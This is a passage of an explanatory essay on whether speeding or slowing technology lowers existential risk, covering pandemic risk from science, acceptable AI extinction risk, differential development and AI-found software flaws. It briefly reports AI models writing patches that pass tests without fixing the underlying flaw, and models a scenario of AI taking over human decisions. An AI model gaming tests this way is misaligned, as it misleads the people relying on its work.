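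But suppose the transition risk at today's speed is 0.4 instead. The total is then 0.5, and halving the speed lowers it to 0.4, the lowest possible total. The safest speed is still positive, but it is half of today's, so the paper doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that people should steer and reinforce but not brake. To know whether to speed up or slow down, we would need to know how much of the danger comes from new steps and how much from the world as it already is.

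Good policy may make faster progress safer even when the danger comes from new advances. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects people from many laboratories' experiments at once, so its cost doesn't double when the number of experiments does. Safety equipment that each laboratory needs for itself lacks this advantage. In their 2024 model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat all safety measures like wastewater monitoring, and they warn that this exaggerates the benefit of doing many things at once.

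### Science and engineered pandemics

Clancy, the economist who valued a small boost to US growth at over a trillion dollars, has also estimated the harm faster science could do. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) weighs the usual benefits of science against the danger that small groups, or even individuals, will use new biology to engineer pandemics. Clancy concentrates on biology partly because universities still make most of its basic advances, whereas a few large companies drive progress in AI, so a donor who makes universities more productive is more likely to affect biology than AI.

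Clancy compares the world on its present course with one where all science stops for a year. The pause eventually leaves incomes about 0.25 per cent lower in every later year. People also lose about 0.19 years of life expectancy, his estimate of what science contributes in a normal year. But they become able to make these viruses a year later. The delay is useful because something else, possibly advanced AI, might remove the danger before it begins.

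He explains the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger starts. An extra year of science exposes the child to an extra year of risk, with a chance d of death. If the child dies, the grandchild will never live either, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefits of the extra year arrive late, in time for the grandchild. They improve the grandchild's life by about 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.26 per cent through better health. The two sides balance when

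2d = 0.125% + 0.26%, so d ≈ 0.2% a year

Below that level of risk, the parent should want science to continue. Clancy's full model gives similar answers. His summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, puts the break-even rise in the yearly death rate between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. He lowered it to roughly 0.15 per cent in the May 2024 version.

To estimate the actual risk, Clancy used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 170 participants were experts on the subject, and half were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-term questions. The participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group and then with the other group, and could revise them after each stage. The typical superforecaster's final estimate was a 4 per cent chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill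 more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The typical expert's estimate was about 10 per cent.

Clancy had to convert such answers into yearly death rates, which widened the gap between the groups. He estimated that the experts expected about 20 times as many deaths a year from the new dangers as the superforecasters did. Even so, the forecasts imply a rise of only 0.002 to 0.04 per cent a year, well below the break-even level. If a pandemic could kill many people but not end civilisation, the benefits of science would outweigh the harms on either forecast.

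The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The experts' forecasts of extinction were 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, one variant of the model favours slower science for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than 400 years of present-day welfare. In the May 2024 version, this threshold is 100 years.

Clancy says that people who believe the superforecasters would need to value the future extremely highly to reach the same conclusion. If the threshold rises in proportion to the fall in risk, forecasts 140 times lower would move it from 400 years to roughly 56,000. That is still far short of Ord's million years, so someone who counted all of those million years equally would prefer slower science on either group's forecasts, as long as the other assumptions of that version held.

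This is why some readers objected to Clancy's discount rate. Clancy gives future people's welfare less weight because the world may soon change so much that we can no longer use past trends to predict the effects of science, not because he thinks future people matter less. He assumes the chance of such a change is the same every year. A constant discount rate of 1 per cent makes an endless future at today's level worth 100 years of present welfare, and a rate of 0.25 per cent makes it worth 400. Choosing a rate of that size therefore largely determines whether the future passes the threshold.

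One reader of Clancy's summary argued that the discount rate should fall over time, because we may be much more uncertain about ten years from now than about today, but hardly more uncertain about the year 1,000,010 than about 1,000,000. The reader thought this applied especially to extinction, whose effects last. Another reader defended Clancy with an argument like Barnett's, that nobody can foresee how today's choices will affect the world in 10,000 years. That seems true of most choices, including most scientific discoveries, but not of extinction.

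Clancy thinks better and faster science is very unlikely to do more harm than good. He finds the lower forecasts more believable, suspects that dangerous abilities in biology will arrive whatever happens to scientific institutions, and thinks there is a reasonable chance that faster science will produce countermeasures sooner. In the summary, he estimates that a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving a dollar each to 220 people who earn $50,000 a year. In the May 2024 version, the estimate is about 70 people.

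His preference for the superforecasters now looks more questionable. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had. This matters for biology because the main obstacle to making biological weapons has been the skill required, as Clancy notes, and AI could supply some of it. Forecasters who expected slow progress in AI may have overestimated how long that obstacle would last.

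Still, forecasters who were wrong about the speed of AI may be right about how many people want to start a pandemic, or how well governments would respond to one. The tournament had only 14 experts on biological security, so another 14 could easily have given a different typical answer. And if AI companies are going to make these skills widely available anyway, pausing university science would delay the danger by less than Clancy's model assumes. So although Todd's finding is a reason to take the risk more seriously, it is a weaker reason to slow down science.

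### When it makes sense to hold back

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how the speed of progress affects the chance of survival. Jones instead asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for the wealth that AI might bring. According to *AI acceleration* from Faster, please!, he concludes that most people dislike risk enough that they should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not be worth the danger.

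How much extinction risk people should accept depends heavily on the coefficient of risk aversion. Suppose people now consume ten times the minimum needed for life to be worth living, and AI will either make them a hundred times richer or kill everyone at once. With a coefficient of 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption as a multiple of that minimum. It would triple, from ln 10 to ln 1,000, so people should accept any risk of extinction up to two in three. With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing is 1 − 1/C, where C is the same multiple. It would rise only from 0.9 to 0.999, so people should refuse any risk above about 10 per cent. If they already consumed a hundred times the minimum, the limit would be about 1 per cent.

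Jones found an exception if AI also helped people live longer. They might then reasonably accept more risk, because they would be weighing a possible loss of life against a gain in life. For someone who is old or ill, living longer could matter far more than becoming richer.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner extended this approach in *The Economics of p(doom)* (revised April 2026). They compare two worlds. In one, humans keep making the important decisions, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year and AI poses no existential risk. In the other, AI systems take over those decisions and growth could reach 30 per cent a year, but their goals might lead to human extinction. The table gives the highest risk that a society seeking to maximise human welfare should accept, at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

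| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after the takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(In one sentence Growiec and Prettner give the figure for 1.5 as 0.0028 per cent, but their calculations give a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

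They prefer a coefficient above 1, which fits most estimates for individuals, so they lean toward caution. But they worry that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the decision for everyone, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. Whatever the coefficient, they find that society should be willing to pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction.

A more patient society can accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, even though it would require a certain extinction to come later. With a coefficient of 1, lowering the discount rate from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 45 to 88 per cent, because the society cares more about the centuries of wealth it might gain. The same change moves the earliest acceptable date of certain extinction from 42 to 267 years away.

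Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a coefficient above 1, and they favour faster progress. In their model, people who gain little from more consumption spend their wealth on safety. In Growiec and Prettner's paper, such people have little reason to risk their lives to become richer. The two papers reach different conclusions largely because Growiec and Prettner compare AI with a world free of existential risk, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the world is already at risk and that technology might eventually make it safe.

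As a rough calculation, suppose wellbeing is already close to its ceiling, the world without advanced AI has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, and AI would end that risk permanently if it went well. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, society should then accept a one-off risk from AI of up to 0.001 ÷ 0.031, or about 3 per cent, which is more than ten times Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 per cent. At a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, it should accept a risk of up to one in three.

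If the hazard rate is much lower, there is almost no reason to take the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000 per century, or roughly 0.001 per cent a year. If that were the only danger AI could remove, a society with a 3 per cent discount rate should accept a one-off risk of only about 0.03 per cent.

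The same essay argues directly for delay. It estimates that developing superintelligent AI a year later would lower the risk from AI by about 1 per cent and add only 0.0001 per cent of natural risk. The argument depends mostly on the first estimate. Delay helps if people use the time to improve the odds, for example by learning how to control such systems. If only the date changed, humanity would face the same gamble a year later, as in Jones's Russian roulette.

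The essay's comparison covers nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural dangers, but leaves out engineered pandemics. If the experts in Clancy's tournament are right about those, and advanced AI would help prevent them, a year of waiting could be considerably more dangerous than the essay suggests.

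## Which kinds of progress lower risk relative to others?

Whether faster or slower technological progress would be safer depends a great deal on which technologies arrive first. Bostrom's 2002 proposal, differential technology development, is to change that order by both holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones.

Bostrom started from doubts about bans. He thought that nobody could reliably block a technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent countries and nobody can watch them all. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But if someone built tiny machines that copied themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. People can still change how soon each technology arrives, and perhaps the order. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) reprints Bostrom's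 original passage and comments on it.

So the principle doesn't require anyone to give up a technology forever. *Differential technological development*, an online summary of the idea, quotes Bostrom's clearer statement of this from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Even if people will eventually gain every important technological capability unless research effectively stops, he wrote, it still matters when they develop a technology, who develops it and in what circumstances. His 2019 version of the principle puts more weight on existential risk and also includes protection against natural dangers.

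In a hypothetical example, a weapon arrives in year 20 and the defence against it in year 30. The hazard rate is 0.5 per cent a year between those dates and zero otherwise.

| | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years without defence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 5% |
| Everything four years sooner | Year 16 | Year 26 | 10 | 5% |
| Only the defence four years sooner | Year 20 | Year 26 | 6 | 3% |
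| Only the weapon four years later | Year 24 | Year 30 | 6 | 3% |

Speeding up progress as a whole leaves the gap between the weapon and the defence unchanged. Speeding up only the defence shortens the gap, as does delaying only the weapon. The world still ends up with both technologies in every row.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are, even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never stopped it altogether, but they probably stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop. A partial ban of that sort can provide the extra years required in the last row of the table.

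### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

In a 2022 preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues call a technology risk-increasing if it does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. They describe three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk.

A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. For example, a DNA synthesizer could check every sequence before making it and block known viruses, while still making everything a vaccine laboratory needs. The check makes only the machines that have it safer, so an older machine without it would be as dangerous as before.

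A defensive technology reduces the harm from a dangerous technology without changing the dangerous technology itself. For example, good masks and filtered air would protect people from an engineered virus no matter who made it or what machine they used, but only if those people had the masks or filtered air.

A substitute technology offers similar benefits with less risk. The standard example is low-emission energy, such as a wind farm that can supply electricity that would otherwise come from burning coal. A substitute reduces risk only if people use it in place of the riskier technology. If a country builds the wind farm but burns as much coal as before, it has more electricity but its emissions don't fall.

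Earlier work on responsible innovation mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues look at how technologies affect each other. Their approach requires people who can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. They find that both conditions sometimes hold, and that the approach can be useful even after a harmful technology has spread. For example, wind and solar power still help, even though coal had been in use for centuries before they became cheap.

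Protective technology is of little use if governments can't agree to use it. Bostrom's 2002 paper named peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper as beneficial in almost any scenario. Sandbrink and colleagues see merit in counting methods and principles for designing institutions as technologies. The wider idea, sometimes called differential intellectual progress, is to advance wisdom, institutions and the ability to cooperate faster than the knowledge that creates new dangers.

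Christiano's argument about the balance between creating problems and solving them suggests, as a rough guess, that social science helps on average and hard science hurts. Physics and biology give people new powers, including powers to harm, while research on institutions and decisions mostly helps them use the powers they have. But the exceptions are large enough that a discipline's average is weak evidence about any one project in it. Vaccine research is hard science that protects people, and a better theory of persuasion would be as useful to a dictator as to a health ministry.

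### Current attempts to apply the principle

The best-known current version is defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) expects technology to make the future far brighter than the present. But he thinks the world puts too much effort into some kinds of technology and too little into others, and that the profit motive won't correct this by itself.

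*d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) restates his position with a stronger political condition. He favours technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help people do harm, and that also spread power instead of leaving a small elite to decide for everyone. He compares the kind of defence he wants to democratic Switzerland and contrasts it with a feudal lord's castle. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines and a growing interest in clean indoor air.

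By then, Bitcoinist reported, Buterin also thought that accelerating good technology was not enough. According to Coinlive, he proposed legal liability for those who develop, deploy or use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" implemented through industrial computing hardware. These proposals bring d/acc closer to the half of Bostrom's principle about delay.

The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a plan in which the more careful AI companies race ahead of their rivals, use their lead to make dangerous AI safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is much the same as openly trying to dominate, because in both cases a group that considers itself good accelerates to build AI before the bad people do. Bostrom's 2002 paper had left room for this sort of reasoning by saying that advances which help attack and defence equally are an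 advantage when made by countries "we identify as responsible". If several companies each identify themselves as responsible, they will race each other.

Buterin would combine public access to AI models with widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He claims only medium confidence. One difficulty with his alternative is that anyone who can download a powerful model to protect a network can also use it to break into one.

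Buterin's first essay inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme to help founders, according to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

In March 2025 Forethought listed AI tools that it thought worth speeding up. Some, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, would help people anticipate what will happen. Others would help rivals reach agreements, for instance by negotiating without revealing either side's secrets or by checking that everyone keeps to a treaty. The rest would address particular dangers by screening DNA orders, detecting new diseases early enough to contain them, securing computers, or automating research into AI safety.

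Customers will pay for many of these tools anyway, so Forethought expects that extra effort might speed up the most profitable ones by only weeks or months, and perhaps by years those that are harder to sell or imagine. With AI advancing this quickly, a few months could still determine whether a protection arrives before the danger it addresses. Much of the work is fairly routine, such as collecting examples to train an AI system, devising tests of its performance, or designing an interface that officials will use. Builders can also start without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many people to agree.

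Forethought suggested that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools. One reader gave up several contracts in 2025 to recruit builders full time, and reported after two months that it was hard to persuade a sizable part of that community to switch to this work. The recruiter could also name hardly any applications worth supporting wholeheartedly. The field may need programmers less than it needs people who can work out what a treaty inspector or a disease-control office would use.

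### Technologies that are hard to classify

Forethought warns that some of its own tools could do harm. Software that helps people coordinate might also help a small group seize and keep power. Nielsen thinks such ambiguity is common. He has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to influence someone's thoughts.

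A missile shield can encourage attack as well as defend against it, because a country protected from retaliation has less reason not to strike first. Its enemies then have more reason to worry. Nielsen counts vaccines as clearly protective overall, though an army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could release the disease against everyone else. In 2019 Bostrom gave some forms of geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) as an example of technology not to develop, because they might let one person alter the climate drastically. Others see geoengineering as a possible protection from climate change.

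What people consider protective also depends on what they fear at the time. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be good to develop superintelligent AI early, because it would help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen points out that it might help attackers more. He suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, partly because fewer worry about nanotechnology and many more worry about AI. Yet he finds it at least plausible that AI will be essential for building protections. Bostrom also listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless it is designed with great care. Some of the classifications people use to choose projects today will probably look just as odd in twenty years.

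Nielsen thinks some technologies can still be sorted by their effect on risk. Better aircraft safety engineering clearly reduces it, and technologies already in use are often easy enough to judge. For newer ones, he recommends repeated reviews by independent people with different outlooks, and more historical research into which technologies surprised everyone. He considers the matter urgent because funders already support work they believe is protective. He notes that some research intended to make AI safe may have sped up AI development.

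### Finding software flaws faster than people repair them

A defence can fail if people don't use it, even when everyone agrees that it is a defence. Software security provided a large practical test in 2026. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, so the ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. That April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding flaws. The project was in effect an attempt to let defenders use such a model before attackers could. Anthropic did not release Mythos generally, and it warned that many other companies would soon have a model as capable.

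The share of flaws that AI models found on one academic test rose from under 20 per cent in early 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026). Repair was much slower than discovery. The May figures below for reported and repaired flaws come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

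| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog tripled. Some of that backlog consists of false alarms, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the reports without an independent check.

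In November, the security company VulnCheck published a less favorable count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, for Infosecurity Magazine, that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

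*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how the two sets of figures differ. Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck counts only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Anthropic's figure was 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so it rose by 208 in the two months when VulnCheck's rose by 15. On either measure, AI found flaws far faster than people repaired them.

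The delay came mostly from the work people had to do. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws, about one in six, and Anthropic had not yet passed on all the flaws they confirmed. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then had to work out which reports mattered. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

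Companies that repaired their own software did better. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These firms have paid staff and control their own code.

AI could also take over some of the repair work, but that seems harder to automate. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely closed every route an attacker could use without breaking something else. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Six difficult cases can't show how well AI would repair ordinary flaws, and newer models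 may do better.

So far the backlog seems to have done little damage. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. A flaw that only Anthropic and the maintainer know about doesn't help an attacker until someone else finds it. But if models like Mythos become widely available before the repairs reach users, attackers will be able to find many of the same flaws. Anthropic cautions that even a released patch may not have reached most users.

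Someone who wanted to make software safer in late 2026 would therefore probably have done more good by checking reports, writing repairs or getting people to install them than by building another tool to find flaws. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that sends maintainers a reproducible proof of every flaw. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. That is a tiny number next to Anthropic's, and the figures are his own, but they suggest that maintainers will act on reports they can trust.

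### Is safety simply part of progress?

The progress advocate Jason Crawford doubts that protective technology should be treated as a separate category. He thinks that no technology is inherently safe or dangerous, and that people make things safe when safety is one of their goals. When they pursue only power, speed or abundance, they tend to create risk as a side effect. He considers slowing progress across the board a fundamental mistake and would rather speed up protections. But he dislikes the argument that we should build protections because dangerous technologies are too hard to stop. Most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, he says, so we should want to have them and to make them safe.

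This describes rather well the engineer who builds order checks into a cheaper DNA synthesizer. The best reply comes from the history that Crawford himself recounts. When X-rays were new, people panicked that men would see through women's clothes, and nobody worried about burns or cancer. Alexander Fleming foresaw that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed them for years anyway. People have mostly made technology safe after it had killed someone. Crawford accepts that this can't work for existential risk. But if a protection has to be ready first, people may have to delay a valuable technology, and patients who need it will suffer from the delay.

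Nielsen argues that markets give companies a good reason to build protection when customers suffer the harm themselves and can see what caused it. After three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, the Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this a "safety loop". The loop works badly when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on people who never bought the product. For example, refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which was dangerous in a kitchen, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safer for the owner but damaged the ozone layer for everyone.

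Nielsen concludes that institutions have to reward protective work much more strongly than they do. He mentions taxes on risk, a venture capital fund for protective technology, and better ways to pay for things that benefit everyone. But whoever hands out the rewards must first recognise protective work, and companies will describe almost anything as protective once there is money in it. Nielsen acknowledges that it is hard to tax a harm nobody can measure. He also fears that a society that put safety above everything else would damage itself in the long run, and he suspects that rules introduced since about 1970 have already slowed innovation somewhat.

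Institutions could avoid part of this problem by paying for specific results. For example, a fund that paid maintainers for each confirmed flaw they repaired wouldn't need a theory of which technologies are defensive. It would still need skilled people to review the repairs, because Mierczuk and colleagues found that a patch can pass its tests and still leave attackers a way in.

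## Does one person's choice change what gets built?

A fund that pays people to repair software is useful only if its money changes what they do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, think that what people choose to work on makes little difference in the long run. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now.

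If they are right about the order in which technologies arrive, nobody can speed up a defence relative to a weapon, and an engineer who turns down a dangerous project gives up a salary and achieves nothing by it.

### The case that the future is fixed

Several people often invent the same thing around the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium. A German and a British engineer ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. Barnett and colleagues argue that once the earlier ones exist, the next follows quickly. They estimate that enough computing power to train the AI model GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

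Societies that had never met also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

People have held some technologies back, including human cloning and, in the United States, nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could substitute for it, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

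They conclude that people will always develop a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage. AI that can do every job would offer that kind of advantage, so they think somebody will build it. They want it built sooner because they expect it to bring cures and great wealth.

### Which of these claims survive

Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, answered the essay point by point the same month in *Technocalvinism*. He named the essay's view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved.

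Drago's best historical example is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built a paved road that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles, but nobody there used carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Mexico has wheels today because Europeans brought them, so their presence doesn't show that the Aztecs would have adopted the wheel on their own. And if a theory allows unlimited time for a technology to appear, no evidence can disprove it.

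The example applies less well today, though. A useful idea could go unused for centuries in a society without printing or patents, but that is less likely now that researchers in thousands of laboratories read each other's work.

Renewable energy does more damage to the argument. Barnett and colleagues treat energy as the easy case, because people who give up one source can turn to another. Drago points out that there was once no good substitute for fossil fuels. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power while it was still too expensive to compete, and it became cheap partly because manufacturers learned as they built more. So whether a dangerous technology has a substitute can depend on what people chose to work on decades earlier. (Drago says that renewables provide close to half of all electricity. The worldwide share is nearer a third, but his point doesn't depend on the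 figure.)

Drago also uses AI as an example. Google chose to publish the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, and rivals might have made the same choices a little later.

The claim about decisive advantage mostly holds. If a technology would make a country much richer or stronger within a few years, and many groups can build it, one person's refusal to work on it is very unlikely to keep it from ever being built.

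Simultaneous invention shows that people with the same tools tend to take the same next step, but it doesn't show which step comes first when several are possible. As Drago says, people can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. That is a large concession, because delaying a weapon until the defence against it is closer makes catastrophe less likely, even if both still arrive. They end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if engineers can change when a technology arrives.

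Even people who largely share their determinism reject the conclusion. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, draws a comparison with the end of the British Empire. India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died in India. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that people can still decide who benefits from it. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity might become better at acting together.

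### How often people invent the same thing separately

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton counted more than 260 such cases. He argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough researchers are focused on the problem. The second condition leaves room for choice, since researchers and their funders decide which problems to focus on.

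A list of discoveries made independently more than once can't show how common they are, so Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that had also counted discoveries made only once. In one of these, a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the academics were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten to a project at some point before finishing it was about 2.5 per cent.

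Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a database where biologists deposit protein structures before publishing them. Deposits usually stay confidential until publication, so two teams can finish the same work without knowing it. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the writer Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 to see whether anyone else had described a plausible version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded.

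| What the researchers counted | Share with independent work by someone else |
|---|---|
| Historic inventions, including descriptions and failed attempts | 55% |
| Historic inventions, successes and near-successes only | 38% |
| Protein projects in a late race to publish | 5% |
| Academic research projects in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| US patents reinvented within ten years | At most about 8% |
| US patent applications in a formal dispute over who was first | 0.02% |

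The figures vary so much mainly because important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the structures that looked most likely to be widely cited attracted many more teams. Even for important inventions, Potter's count is lower than Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter may still have overestimated how many inventions had a backup, since he counted a 1926 patent for a transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. But researchers usually abandon a problem once someone has solved it, so nobody knows how many of them would have succeeded a few years later.

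Clancy has calculated what such rates imply if someone drops an idea. If the chance that anyone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. For an important idea with a 10 per cent chance each year, it is 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the central parts of human knowledge would develop much the same way without any particular person, but that the less central parts would differ.

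At 10 per cent a year, though, the average wait is about ten years. So when one person drops an invention, it can arrive much later, even if someone else will almost certainly make it. The delay would be far shorter if many teams were close to the goal, as they were with the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for it on the same day. Sometimes there is no rush. According to an excerpt from Potter on the blog (Roughly) Daily, all the technical and scientific groundwork for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put it together.

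Researchers' work also depends on whom they talk to. The First World War split science into two camps. Citations of work from the other side fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share, and the topics the two sides studied diverged further each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans had barely studied. When the two communities could talk freely again, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

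The number of competitors can also affect how carefully people work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams finished proteins that looked very promising more than two months sooner than proteins that looked much less promising, but the quality of the structures was substantially lower. They also asked researchers in several fields to imagine a very competitive project, and the researchers said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

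So a person who joins a race may make everyone else hurry, even without changing who wins. Later teams corrected most of the poor protein structures, at an estimated cost of $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971, but nobody could correct an existential catastrophe.

Researchers also seem to overestimate their competition. The 822 biologists Hill and Stein surveyed thought they had a 27 per cent chance of being beaten to publication after submitting a paper. The actual figure was 3 per cent. Someone who is sure that another team would do the same work next month may well be wrong.

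### Taking a job that someone else would take

Most people who worry about this are choosing a job, not deciding whether to invent something. Their replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if they declined it. If they accept, they displace the person who would otherwise have had the job, and that person does something else. The counterfactual effect of taking the job is therefore

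own output − replacement's output + what the displaced person does instead

Output here means the effect on the world, so harm counts as negative output. The cases below are invented. In every row but the last, the person who gets the job is slightly better at it than the next candidate.

| Job | Own output | Replacement's output | Displaced person does instead | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
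| Harmful, next candidate finds harmless work | −100 | −80 | 0 | −20 |
| Harmful, next candidate joins a rival | −100 | −80 | −80 | −100 |
| Harmful, nobody else would have filled it | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Helpful, next candidate leaves the field | +100 | +80 | 0 | +20 |
| Helpful, next candidate does other helpful work | +100 | +80 | +70 | +90 |
| Helpful, next candidate was better and leaves the field | +100 | +120 | 0 | −20 |

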